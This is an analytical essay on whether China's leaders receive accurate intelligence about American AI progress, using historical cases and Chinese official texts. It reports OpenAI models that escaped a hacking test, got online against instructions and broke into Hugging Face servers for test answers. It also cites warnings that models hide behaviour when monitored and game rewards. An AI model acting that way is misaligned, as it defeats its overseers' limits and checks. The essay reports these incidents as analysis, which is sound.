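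Deng Xiaoping attacked Vietnam in 1979 to punish it for invading Cambodia and moving closer to the Soviet Union. He had in mind China's quick victory over India in 1962, but the Cultural Revolution had since badly damaged the army. People were afraid to speak candidly about the army's condition in formal meetings, and Deng seems to have grasped it only in January, through informal contacts, when he had already committed himself. The army advanced slowly, suffered heavy casualties and failed to impress Hanoi. Much of what Deng lacked was information about his own side's strength. In a comparison of China's AI with a rival's, Chinese officials would also have most reason to distort the information about China's own strength.

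Some historians argue that Deng wanted the war for domestic reasons, either to expose the army's weakness and reform it or to show that he controlled it. Jost answers that the main evidence for the first motive is a speech from late in the conflict, which reads like an excuse. As for the second, Deng had helped plan the war, so a poor result could have damaged his authority.

### The collision near Hainan

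On 1 April 2001, an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane and a Chinese fighter collided about 70 miles off the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died. The EP-3 made an emergency landing on Hainan, and China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. Beijing said that the American plane had suddenly veered into the fighter, and *Sino-US negotiation on the Air-collision Incident* (2001), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, repeated this version after the crew had gone home. The American account, in which Wang flew too close and misjudged the distance, is much more likely. The EP-3 was a slow propeller plane as big as a Boeing 737, and the Americans had earlier video of Wang flying recklessly near their aircraft.

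By then China had siloed institutions. According to Mulvenon's *Civil-Military Relations and the EP-3 Crisis*, the military's report probably rose through several levels of command to the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, and perhaps went straight from there to the Politburo Standing Committee. Officers at each level could improve the story before any civilian saw it, and only the armed forces had access to the surviving Chinese pilot and the radar tracks. A civilian leader would have needed strong evidence to accuse the generals of lying, but he could get it only by questioning their story. President Jiang Zemin also had a reason not to question the story, because he wanted the generals' support to stay on as the commission's chairman.

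American officials recalled in ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016) that nobody was available at China's Foreign Ministry that Sunday morning, and that most senior leaders were reportedly planting trees for Arbor Day. The ministry did not see the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, until about nine that night.

At one meeting Prueher, a retired admiral and former navy pilot, explained why the Chinese account was physically implausible. If the two planes had been flying side by side at the same speed, the fighter would have moved well ahead by the time the EP-3 turned and crossed the gap. Jim Moriarty, an American diplomat who was there, describes the reaction in The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part II* (2026). The men he took for soldiers sat stone-faced, while the Foreign Ministry officials looked shocked. Moriarty was convinced, judging only from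 their expressions, that the officials had just realised the army had deceived them.

China's leaders had some independent information. The Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001) reports that Washington had formally protested dangerous interceptions the previous December. It also describes Jiang and his diplomats as leading the response throughout, and Jiang as secure enough to leave for Latin America on 4 April. The leaders may therefore have doubted the military's story but repeated it because backing down would have been humiliating. Mulvenon thinks it may be impossible to know whether the army lied to them.

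*China after Mao* (2024), a chapter of Jost's book, contrasts the 2001 crisis with the war of 1979. Officials in 1979 were afraid to tell the leader the truth, whereas in 2001 they had reason not to contest one another's reports. The second problem can arise even under a leader nobody fears. If the Ministry of State Security had the only source inside an American AI laboratory and reported straight to Xi, government computer scientists would have no chance to say that the source had misunderstood what he saw.

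### Candour under Xi

Jost told ChinaTalk he was reasonably convinced that Xi had inherited siloed institutions, with the military separate from the civilian agencies. He doubts that the National Security Commission did much to change this, because its membership resembled that of the group it replaced and it has apparently focused on domestic matters. Xi has meanwhile tightened his personal control of the armed forces, which lets generals report to him without civilian agencies checking what they say. Jost thinks the dismissals of ministers and generals have probably made officials less candid, but most of the evidence comes from very low ranks, and outsiders don't know whether the people who meet Xi are equally afraid.

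A possible example of bad advice is the Chinese spy balloon that drifted over the United States in early 2023 and led Washington to call off a visit by its secretary of state. Jost (2023), in *The Bad Advice Plaguing Beijing's Foreign Policy*, argues that Xi would probably not have approved the flight had he known the consequences. The planners may not have consulted the diplomats, so Xi could have been unaware of the risk without anyone misleading him.

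Since then Xi has gone much further in removing senior officers. In January 2026 the authorities announced investigations of the generals Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli (CNA, 2026, *China removes ex-top general Zhang from Central Military Commission*). By July the Central Military Commission had shrunk from seven members in 2022 to two, one of them Xi (Intelligence Online, 2026, *La recomposition de la Commission militaire centrale a commencé*). The Straits Times called the campaign the country's biggest military purge in half a century (2026, *Xi replaces anti-corruption leader in purge of China’s army*). In September China announced the removal of Zhang and Liu over allegations of disloyalty and corruption (Ruberry, 2026, *Xi purges top generals for ‘disloyalty’*).

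Zhang had been a close ally of Xi, so the remaining generals have reason to think that nobody is safe. The Straits Times' *China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) describes both Xi's stronger control and doubts about the army's readiness for war. The effect on candour is harder to judge. The published accusations don't include giving unwelcome advice, and some officers may decide that hiding things from Xi is now riskier than telling him. If the corruption charges are true, Xi eventually learned what his commanders had been hiding. The purge matters less for news of American AI than for plans to attack Taiwan, since much of the AI news would reach Xi through scientists and civilian intelligence.

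Xi may be making the Party's civilian bodies more orderly. In June 2025 he chaired a Politburo meeting on new rules for the institutions that coordinate policy. According to China Brief (2025), a Jamestown Foundation journal, the rules may strengthen the bodies through which Xi works and give more formal authority to Cai Qi, who runs the General Office, or other leaders may be using them to force Xi to follow procedure. In either case, agencies could still keep their reports on American AI from one another.

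Americans who dealt with Jiang think bad news would be less likely to reach Xi than it was to reach Jiang. In The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part I* (2026), Prueher recalls that a senior aide to Jiang warned him the Foreign Ministry would not always convey his views as he wished. The aide named two men close to Jiang who could, and Prueher used them during the EP-3 talks. Moriarty doubts that such channels would exist in another crisis, and asks who would tell Xi an unpleasant truth. But collective leadership did not stop Jiang's government from adopting the military's story in 2001.

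### The American missile gap

Under President Eisenhower, the United States had a free press, an opposition party and, in Jost's terms, integrated institutions, yet it still badly overestimated a rival's new technology. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, American agencies issued joint National Intelligence Estimates of how many intercontinental missiles the Soviets would soon have.

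| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 prototypes between mid-1958 and mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | 100 in 1960, and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | About 35 on launchers in mid-1960, and 140 to 200 in mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers already in operation |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |

The Soviet Union had about four operational launchers in 1961, so the February 1960 forecast was 35 to 50 times too high. The August 1958 estimate rested largely on what Soviet industry could build. But the first Soviet missile was huge and slow to prepare for launch, and Soviet leaders deployed only a handful while they waited for a better one. A Chinese analyst could make a similar mistake by estimating how fast American companies could reach AGI and assuming they will go that fast.

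American U-2 spy planes had found no missile bases in the parts of the Soviet Union they photographed, but they had missed much of the country. The flights ended in May 1960, when the Soviets shot down one of the planes. That August, the first successful spy satellite mission photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. By September 1961, satellites had covered most of the likely missile sites. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, had also reported that his country had very few missiles.

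Several groups gained from the high estimates of Soviet missile numbers. The US Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles, put the number of Soviet launchers at about 120 in June 1961, when the Army and Navy thought there were only a few. Democrats, including John F. Kennedy in his 1960 presidential campaign, used the supposed missile gap to accuse Eisenhower of neglecting defence. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gained too, by boasting of missiles he did not have.

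Open criticism did little to correct the error, because most of the critics wanted higher figures. Eisenhower doubted that there was a gap, but he would not reveal the secret photographs that supported him. The rivalry between the armed services was more useful, because each could record its dissent in the joint estimates and the president could see that the Army and Navy disagreed with the Air Force. Even so, the agencies settled on a low figure only after they had better evidence, and in September 1961 the Air Force still held out for about 50 launchers.

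The Americans took a little under four years to correct the missile estimates. Soviet leaders took slightly longer to settle on mostly cheap responses to Star Wars, but they kept their own shuttle programme going for sixteen years. Missile launchers were also easier to check than the purpose of a shuttle, because satellites could photograph them. These cases therefore only weakly support the idea that open criticism speeds up the correction of secret estimates.

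Kennedy was also slow to give up the claim of a missile gap, which had helped him win office. In February 1961 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap, and the White House disowned the remark. The administration waited until October to announce that the United States was well ahead. By then it had sped up its missile programmes, and the country went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

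## What the public record shows China's leaders have learned about American AI

Reports to Xi on American AI are secret, so outsiders cannot compare them with his public statements, as historians can now do with the estimates of Soviet missiles that Eisenhower and Kennedy received. Outsiders can read only what Xi, the Politburo and the ministries say publicly about AI, and what the Party press prints. When these sources mention an American development, they show that someone in authority had heard of it by then, and sometimes what that person thought of it.

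### How quickly Beijing has reacted

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Five months later, in April 2023, a Politburo meeting stressed the development of AGI, which ChinaTalk identifies as the top leaders' first use of the term. The Politburo normally reviews the economy only three or four times a year, so the long gap may only mean that April was the first convenient occasion.

The Politburo held a study session on AI in October 2018, but Xi did not choose the subject again until April 2025, for the twentieth session since the current Politburo took office. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, points out that the 2025 session came months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, the first Chinese model that many people thought could compete at the frontier. The timing suggests that a Chinese success did more to prompt the session than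 any American one.

By 2026 the Party press was commenting on news about American AI within days. That July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test of their hacking skills. The company had loosened their safety limits but forbidden them direct access to the internet. The models got online anyway, inferred that the model-sharing site Hugging Face might hold material from the test, and broke into its servers. On 24 July the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, carried a commentary by Zhong Yan (2026), *Who Should Take the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?* Zhong compared the models to a student who climbs out of an exam hall to search the teacher's drawers for the answers.

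Two American warnings reached China even faster in September. On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay admitting that no laboratory had solved the problem of monitoring and controlling such systems. Four days later, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Sounds the Alarm* (2026), from the news site Guancha, gave Chinese readers a long account of it. The site explained that engineers grow these models more than they design them, and that extra computing power had driven much of the progress. On 8 September Axios reported that three researchers at Anthropic, another American AI company, feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Cowhig's translation in *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026) shows that the *Global Times* had the story by 10 September.

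| American event | Chinese response | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Politburo mentions AGI, April 2023 | Five months |
| None (DeepSeek releases R1 in China, January 2025) | Politburo study session on AI, April 2025 | Three months |
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face, mid-July 2026 | Commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, 24 July | About a week |
| Pachocki's essay, 6 September 2026 | Guancha's account, 10 September | Four days |
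| Axios on the Anthropic researchers, 8 September 2026 | *Global Times* report, 10 September | Two days |
| American officials say "super intelligence" at the Washington summit, 25 September 2026 | Foreign Ministry statement, 26 September | One day |
| Incidents and warnings of July to September 2026 | *Qiushi* prints a warning of an "intelligence explosion", 16 November | Two to four months |

The more senior outlets took longer to comment, except for the Foreign Ministry, which has to answer journalists. The delay might mean that news reaches senior people slowly, or that everyone heard at once and senior people took more care over what they said, so it doesn't establish when leaders found out.

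The table also leaves out anything that Chinese leaders missed. If an American laboratory published an important paper and nobody in Beijing noticed, there would be no response to list. The fast reactions were to dramatic stories already in the American press, which are the hardest for an official to hide because his superior could read about them in the *Global Times*.

### What Xi and *Qiushi* have said

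Xi and Trump met in May, September and November 2026. After the September visit, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced the dialogue on AI and the channel for incidents in a few lines, and said the next round of talks would be in November. When they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), had one sentence on AI, which said Xi wanted the two countries to guard against its safety risks and make sure it always stayed under human control.

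Xi had been using that formula for months. Xinhua's *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026) reports that in a July speech to the World AI Conference he called for systems to monitor AI, warn of danger and respond to emergencies, "ensuring" that people stayed in control. Chen Zhimin's *China's Three Paths to Leading Global AI Governance* (2026), in the *People's Daily*, quotes the passage at length. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that he made the same point in Washington. We can therefore infer little from the November sentence about what he had learned since July.

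American accounts of the meetings suggest that Xi accepted more of the American view of AI than he has said in public. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the White House's claim that the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". But the Chinese Foreign Ministry said only that it attached importance to the American position (CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026)) and respected the American wording (ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026)). Xinhua kept using "artificial intelligence". After Shenzhen, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they wanted humans involved in military decisions. Neither point is in the Chinese account.

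On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, *Qiushi* published *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (Qing Yuan, 2026). The article said that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraint, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

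Some Chinese readers understood *zhineng baofa*, the phrase for "intelligence explosion", as a looser "burst" of intelligence. The translation matters less here than it did with AGI, because the rest of the sentence is about human survival either way. *Qiushi*'s editors evidently stood by the sentence, since the journal's website repeated it on 27 November, eight days after the summit.

In September VandeHei wrote that China did not get worked up about rogue AI ending humanity. Qing's one sentence makes that claim harder to maintain without qualification, but Qing devoted much more space to other complaints, such as rich countries' possession of 87% of large models. The article never called for slower development or said when an explosion might come. Some readers thought it expressed the journal's own view and not a change of policy. Its timing also suggests a diplomatic use, since a warning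 about shared dangers is useful to a leader about to discuss them with an American president.

Even so, an official who wanted Xi to believe that American AI was only good at summarising meetings would now have to contradict the Party's journal. Qing also wrote that advanced agents were showing signs of continuous self-improvement and that older assessment methods could not predict the limits of their abilities. So the possibility that matters most for AGI had appeared in a senior publication by November 2026, though it may have reached Xi much earlier or made little impression on him.

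### How seriously Beijing takes AGI

Analysts disagree about what lies behind such texts. Johnson, of the Jamestown Foundation, thinks AGI has become a central goal of Chinese policy. He starts with the 2017 national AI plan, which included research on general intelligence. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo that AI was a strategic lever in global competition and urged scientists to explore uncharted areas of the field. In 2020 researchers founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence with backing from the city and the science ministry. By 2023 the city had a policy for finding new routes to AGI, and in April 2025 Shanghai launched its own AGI programme.

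Johnson accepts that China wants AI in its factories, but he thinks its leaders treat practical adoption and frontier research as two parts of one strategy. In his view, adoption brings growth and public support now, while breakthroughs would later give China control of general intelligence.

Johnson's case depends a good deal on reading AGI into texts that don't mention it. He concedes that Xi did not use the term in 2018. In June 2025 the industry ministry ordered its officials to coordinate "general large models" and models for particular industries, and Johnson concludes that AGI had entered national industrial strategy. But a general large model may be just a chatbot that can do many tasks, and the 2026 Five-Year Plan listed general large models and AGI separately.

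Rinehart reads the April 2025 study session differently from Johnson. Johnson quotes Xi telling the Politburo to seize the opportunity and win the advantage, while Rinehart quotes the state broadcaster's headline, which emphasised self-reliance and an "application-oriented" approach. Both quotations come from official accounts of the meeting. Rinehart also writes that some delegates to China's legislature enthusiastically supported an AGI moonshot in 2023, but that by 2024 most of them saw AGI as a distant goal with little connection to the economy.

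ChinaTalk set out the argument most fully in early 2025, in a debate between an imaginary believer and an imaginary sceptic. The believer cites the Politburo's use of the term in 2023 and Gao Wen, a scientist who had once briefed Xi on AI. Gao wrote in the *People's Daily* in February 2025 that the world was passing from weak AI to strong AI. The sceptic answers that the *People's Daily* had explained the Politburo's term a couple of months after the 2023 meeting. The newspaper contrasted general-purpose AI with specialised AI, said the general kind was at an early stage, and did not describe machines that could outthink people.

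The sceptic's better evidence is about spending. When the industry ministry made AGI a focus of one funding round, the projects called for data centres with just 1,024 advanced chips, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000. In January 2025 the Bank of China promised a trillion yuan for AI over five years, or about $28 billion a year, but the money also had to cover robots, new materials and low-altitude aircraft. The backers of Stargate, an American data centre project, intended to spend $100 billion a year on computing power alone.

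The believer replies that American export controls kept China from buying the chips for large clusters. The sceptic says that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024 and spread them across small, often half-used sites. If so, the shortage can't be the whole explanation, because a government that expected AGI soon would presumably have gathered the chips it had. ChinaTalk judged that the sceptic had won, at least on government policy, but warned that this could change.

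VandeHei found that AI appears 52 times in the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, about five times as often as in the previous plan, and that computing power has its own chapter. He still thinks Beijing puts adoption first, and cites its aim of bringing AI into 90% of the economy by 2030. But he also thinks Beijing and Washington agree that whoever has the most powerful AI will hold power and set the world's standards. A leader who believed that would almost certainly care who reaches AGI.

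Several specialists told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that long-held views were becoming less certain. Sheehan said that China's leaders now cared about AI far more than any other technology. But he thought they saw it as a way to improve every industry, while Americans ask whether each new result means that AGI is close. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, who called himself an outlier, said that Chinese companies were more serious about AGI and self-improving AI than most people believed. A leaked transcript from May 2026, in which DeepSeek's founder told investors that he was devoted to building AGI, supports his view.

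Sheehan's account suggests that even honest reports can mislead. Suppose an American model proves a famous theorem in one month and escapes from a test in the next. A Chinese ministry might file the first under mathematics and the second under cybersecurity, and Xi would get two accurate reports, neither of which mentioned AGI. An American reader would at least ask whether the two events were connected, though he might be wrong to conclude that they were.

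The head of China's main intelligence agency has described AI in similarly limited terms. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reported that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had listed six main risks from AI in a September essay, including a threat to the regime itself, and had warned of "cognitive warfare against China". In public, Chen was more concerned with propaganda than with the American lead, which an intelligence agency might be expected to exaggerate. His analysts might tell Xi a great deal about how foreigners could use AI to influence Chinese opinion, but little about how close anyone was to AGI.

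On the evidence so far, Johnson is probably right that Chinese planners want AGI eventually. He has much less evidence that they expect it soon, and governments have funded fusion power for decades without thinking it was near. The record from 2026 is also more mixed than the adoption-first view allows, because Party members have both set targets for factories and printed a warning about human survival.

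Chinese commentators can also draw opposite conclusions from the same American decision. Jiang Yuhao dismissed Trump's "super intelligence" order as a change of name. Mei Yang (2026), in *From "Artificial Intelligence" to "Super Intelligence"*, saw it as part of an effort to turn AI into a state project of strategic competition. Someone choosing articles for a senior official could make the Americans look foolish or frightening just by selecting which ones to pass on.

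### How wide Chinese writers think the gap is

The experts VandeHei spoke to usually estimated that the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by about half a year. He cited the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, for the figure, and added that nobody can reliably measure the gap and that the estimates change with every new model.

Some Chinese accounts are more flattering to China, though not false. In *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, a September essay for the Chang'an Street Reading Club in Beijing, Zhou Li (2026) wrote that the gap with American AI kept narrowing. Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, had come fourth out of 189 in tests by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It had also come first in a test of website coding. Another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, had beaten OpenAI's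 GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding one kind of security flaw.

A model in fourth place could still be half a year behind. But Zhou did not name the three models above Kimi K3, and he picked specialised tests that Chinese models had won. An official could pass the essay to his superior unchanged, and the superior would think that Chinese and American AI were nearly level.

Other Party publications have been blunter. In June 2026, Yang Jianlei (2026) admitted in *What We Need More of as AI Grows Stronger* that China still depended on others for its most advanced training chips, that foreign companies dominated the main software frameworks, and that China needed more people doing basic research. He was more worried that China had made a habit of following others. He wrote that the core ideas, from deep learning to large language models, had come mostly from the West, which left China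 in the awkward position of having to catch up whenever the technology changed.

Yang's candour about how advanced American AI was, like the *Global Times* article that acknowledged the American lead, is evidence against heavy understatement. But it also served his argument that China should mobilise the whole nation for self-reliant AI. He also offered reassurance by describing the race as shifting from the size of models to their use in industry, where China is strong.

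Chinese companies have their own reasons to admit that they are behind, because they want chips and state money. Chorzempa says they see themselves as fast followers who can build on the results once the Americans have solved the hard problems of safety and control. This also admits a gap, but more comfortably, because it presents being behind as a strategy.

The same gap can look large or small depending on the unit. The Stanford index that the *Global Times* quoted put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, which sounds trivial. Half a year sounds more serious, and it matters more if progress speeds up. If the length of the tasks American models can manage doubles every four months, a six-month lead means tasks 2.8 times as long. If it doubles every two months, the same lead means tasks eight times as long. A ministry could correctly report an unchanged six-month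 gap while the ratio between the task lengths the two countries' models could manage nearly tripled.

### Models that nobody in Beijing can test

All of these comparisons use models that outsiders can try. American laboratories also have stronger models that they haven't released, and Chinese officials know it. Zhong mentioned in July that one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was more capable than OpenAI's flagship and not yet on sale. He learned this from OpenAI's disclosure, which the company might not have made so soon if the model had stayed inside its test.

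Unreleased models make the true gap hard to calculate. Suppose that released Chinese models are six months behind released American ones, that American companies hold their models for five months before release, and that Chinese companies hold theirs for one. The gap between the best models inside the two countries' laboratories is ten months (6 + 5 − 1). If the Chinese companies also waited five months, the gap would be six months. A Chinese analyst can measure the gap between released models and may be able to find out from Chinese companies how long they hold theirs, but has to guess how long American companies do.

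The analyst can base his guess on outside signs, such as how much electricity a company has bought, whom it has hired and how quickly its last few models appeared. Essays like Pachocki's help too, because the chief scientist of OpenAI presumably writes with its private models in mind. Otherwise the analyst needs a spy or a leak. Indirect evidence leaves him much more room for interpretation than a test score does. He can decide that a new data centre is for serving customers if he expects his superior to welcome good news, or that it is for training a secret model if his agency wants a larger budget, and nobody will be able to prove him wrong for a year or more.

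American companies may also mislead China's leaders, as NASA's flight schedule misled Soviet analysts. The companies have reason to hint to investors that remarkable things are coming and to tell regulators that everything is under control.

If an American company used an unreleased model to speed up its own research, the stakes would be highest and the evidence most limited. Chinese experts would at least understand the danger. According to jacquesthibs, the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". But jacquesthibs also has the impression that Chinese companies expect AI to match people without going far beyond them. An expert with that outlook might recognise the first signs of self-improvement but underestimate how far it would go.

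Officials close to the industry are following the technical risks in some detail. In November, Fan Yaolin, a researcher at a centre under the industry ministry, wrote in *What Kind of AGI Do We Need?* (2026) that models may disguise their behaviour when they detect training or monitoring, and that a model that learns to cheat its reward system may go on to exploit its supervisors. He concluded that safeguards added afterwards would fail and that society should want only an AGI it can govern. His concerns show that he has kept up with foreign research, and he works in a part of the government that has reason to play down an American lead. He discussed whether people should want AGI but not who was likely to build it first.

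### What would tell the views apart

The four views of what Xi is told lead to different expectations about what China will publish, spend and do. The table lists these expectations, all of which are inferences.

| If American progress is | Party texts | Spending | After a major American release | After an American setback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understated | Dwell on Chinese test wins and American waste | Steady, then a sudden jump | Calm, until something undeniable happens | Wide publicity |
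| Overstated | Describe secret or military purposes without evidence | Crash programmes ahead of need | Alarm, even if the release is minor | Suspicion that the setback is a trick |
| Reported late | Accurate about models several months old | Follows American spending after a steady delay | The right response, too late | Continued alarm for some months |
| Reported roughly correctly | Specific about strengths and weaknesses on both sides | Follows expert advice and the supply of chips | In proportion to the advance | Prompt, modest reassessment |

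China's response to an American setback would reveal more about what its leaders have been told than its response to an American success. Nearly any government would respond to a startling new model, so that response would fit three of the four views. If a leading American company announced that its next model had fallen short of its expectations and that AGI now looked further off, well-informed leaders would relax a little within weeks, but leaders whose agencies exaggerate would be told that the Americans were hiding something, as Soviet analysts concluded about the shuttle.

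The concentration of China's AI spending would be a better test of whether its leaders believe AGI is near than the total, because China may spend less than it wants to while it is short of chips, or more than AGI requires because it wants robots. ChinaTalk suggested watching for a radical centralising of resources together with a change of tone in public statements. If Beijing moved chips from dozens of half-used sites into two or three enormous ones and gave them to the laboratories most intent on AGI, the move would be hard to explain as an effort to modernise factories. It would show that leaders believed AGI was near, but it would not show whether that belief was correct.

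It is hardest to tell whether Xi hears too little or hears too late, because in both cases nothing happens for a while. The details in *Qiushi* could help separate the two. If it describes in June what American models could do in January, and in December what they could do in July, the news is getting through after a delay. If it publishes nothing about them for a year and then prints a year's worth of alarming facts at once, someone had probably been holding those facts back.

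More texts to compare will come in 2027, when the premier delivers his annual work report in March and the Party congress meets later in the year. Xi could also call another Politburo study session on AI at any time. The official accounts of the 2018 and 2025 sessions focused on theory, chips, software and industry. If the account of the next session mentioned AI systems improving themselves, or American models that were not on sale, it would be the first clear sign that news of the least visible part of American progress had reached the Politburo.

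## What each kind of error would do in a crisis over AGI

A wrong picture of American AI would do the most harm if Xi had to act on it quickly. A leader who thinks a rival may be close to AGI can tolerate the rival's project, bargain over it, sabotage it or attack it openly. He needs little confidence in a report to start talks, since unnecessary talks would do little damage, but he would want far more before firing missiles at a country with nuclear weapons.

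### How often a leader would attack by mistake

The leader in the earlier example initially put the chance that the Americans were close to AGI at 10%, and acted once his estimate passed 25%. Suppose acting here means launching a cyberattack on American data centres. If he trusts his analyst, he attacks whenever he gets a warning. The results for the same 1,000 cases are below.

| What the analyst does | Warnings in 1,000 cases | Attacks when the Americans are close | Attacks when they are not | Failures to act when they are close |
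|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 260 | 80 | 180 | 20 |
| Suppresses half of "close" signals | 130 | 40 | 90 | 60 |
| Turns half of "not close" signals into "close" | 630 | 90 | 540 | 10 |

A leader who attacks once he puts the chance of a breakthrough at 25% must think that missing a real one is three times as bad as attacking needlessly, because the two risks balance at that probability (0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1). If each needless attack counts as one unit of harm and each miss as three, honest reports lead to 240 units of harm, suppressed ones to 270 and exaggerated ones to 570. If he ignored every report and never attacked, the total would be 300, so by his own standards he would be better off with no intelligence service than with one that exaggerates and that he believes.

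Suppression would hurt the leader more than exaggeration only if a missed breakthrough were more than nine times as bad as a needless attack. A missed breakthrough might be that much worse than a needless crash AI programme, which would waste only money. It is much less likely to be that much worse than a needless attack on the United States. So suppression is probably the worse error when a leader is deciding how much to invest, and exaggeration is probably worse when he is deciding whether to attack.

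A higher threshold for attacking would protect a leader from a single bad report. Even a warning he fully trusts raises his belief only to 31%, so if he wanted to be 50% sure, he would not attack until a second, independent source agreed.

### Calm, then a shock

A leader who hears that AGI is far off has no reason to attack anyone over it, so understatement may keep the peace for a while. But he also has no reason to bargain, so if Washington offered to limit its most advanced training in return for Chinese concessions, he would see little point in making them.

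Then an American company announces an advance that nobody can deny. The leader has lost his best chance to negotiate and has learned that his officials misled him. He may now disbelieve reassuring reports that are true. An analyst who correctly told him that the new system posed no immediate military threat would sound like the officials who had just been wrong.

Sputnik surprised American officials, who then exaggerated the threat, forecasting as many as 500 Soviet missiles. But a shock need not lead to war, as Stalin showed when he responded to Hiroshima with a crash programme to build an atomic bomb.

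Crisis exercises at RAND, an American research organisation, suggest what a surprised government might do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario. Players advising the American president first read intelligence that China's Communist Party would spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government support. Both times, the players had to decide whether to believe the technical claims.

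The players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had. Those who expected AGI to give its first owner an advantage recommended more aggressive responses, which would have required the government to cut short its usual procedures. This was a game played by Americans, so it can't predict what the Standing Committee would do. But a government in a hurry is likely to skip some of the procedures for checking the reports it receives.

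### A needless attack

Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* about how dangerous an AGI race would be. RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned the volume's five papers separately.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who is among the more worried, argues that a state might feel it had to strike first, even on incomplete information, if it thought a rival's AI would soon neutralise its nuclear weapons. The Cold War rivals had years to develop ideas about deterrence and ways to build confidence, but AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months.

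The political scientist James Fearon thinks such a strike would rest on a mistake about what AGI can do. A country with nuclear weapons can destroy an attacker's cities without first defeating its army. Fearon argues that AGI could end that threat only by making possible a first strike that destroyed every weapon or a nearly perfect defence. In a first strike, the attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads all at once. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. The other side could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or choose its moves at random. It could overwhelm a missile defence, or get round one by smuggling bombs in.

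Fearon's example is North Korea, which has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, but whose nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. If he is right, China could remain safe from conquest even if the United States reached AGI first and grew much richer. In that case, an accurate report that the Americans were close to AGI would give Xi little reason to attack. Exaggerating AGI's military power could then do more damage than getting its arrival date wrong by several years.

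The argument is strong on invasion, but Chinese leaders also worry about other things. Fearon accepts that AGI could help a country fight for territory such as Taiwan and could make subversion campaigns more effective. He considers mass mind control fanciful and expects more distrust and division instead. A ruling party might well see these as a threat to its survival, and China's minister of state security already lists a threat to the regime among AI's main risks.

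Karl Mueller of RAND points out that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, whether or not it is true, so he cares less about when AGI arrives than about what each side expects from it. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* similarly argues that the military advantages of reaching AGI first are easy to overstate, and that policymakers who accept this have less reason to strike. Fearon's reasoning could restrain Xi only if somebody presented it to him, and a general who wanted money for new weapons would be unlikely to do so.

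Mueller also suggests that China's leaders may not want to attack. They might let the Americans get to AGI first, steal or copy what they could and try to make better use of it. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that a private company had built. In either case, Xi could stay calm despite alarming reports.

Sabotage is more tempting than bombing because it is cheaper and easier to deny. Mueller notes that threats of retaliation work poorly against an attacker who expects to stay hidden, and that a cheap attack can seem worth trying even if it will probably fail. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS study *Superpowers and AGI*, on whether a country that had fallen behind could sabotage the leading country's AGI by cyberattack without provoking large-scale retaliation. Stokes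 was writing about American options, but a planner in Beijing could reason the same way. A leader would presumably need less certainty to approve sabotage than a missile strike, so an exaggerated report is more likely to be enough to persuade them.

Accidents could add to the danger. A publication by Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at a Beijing university, warns that rival powers could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for deliberate escalation. If the OpenAI models that escaped from their test in July 2026 had broken into a Chinese ministry, an intelligence service that had been predicting an American attack could have cited the break-in as proof.

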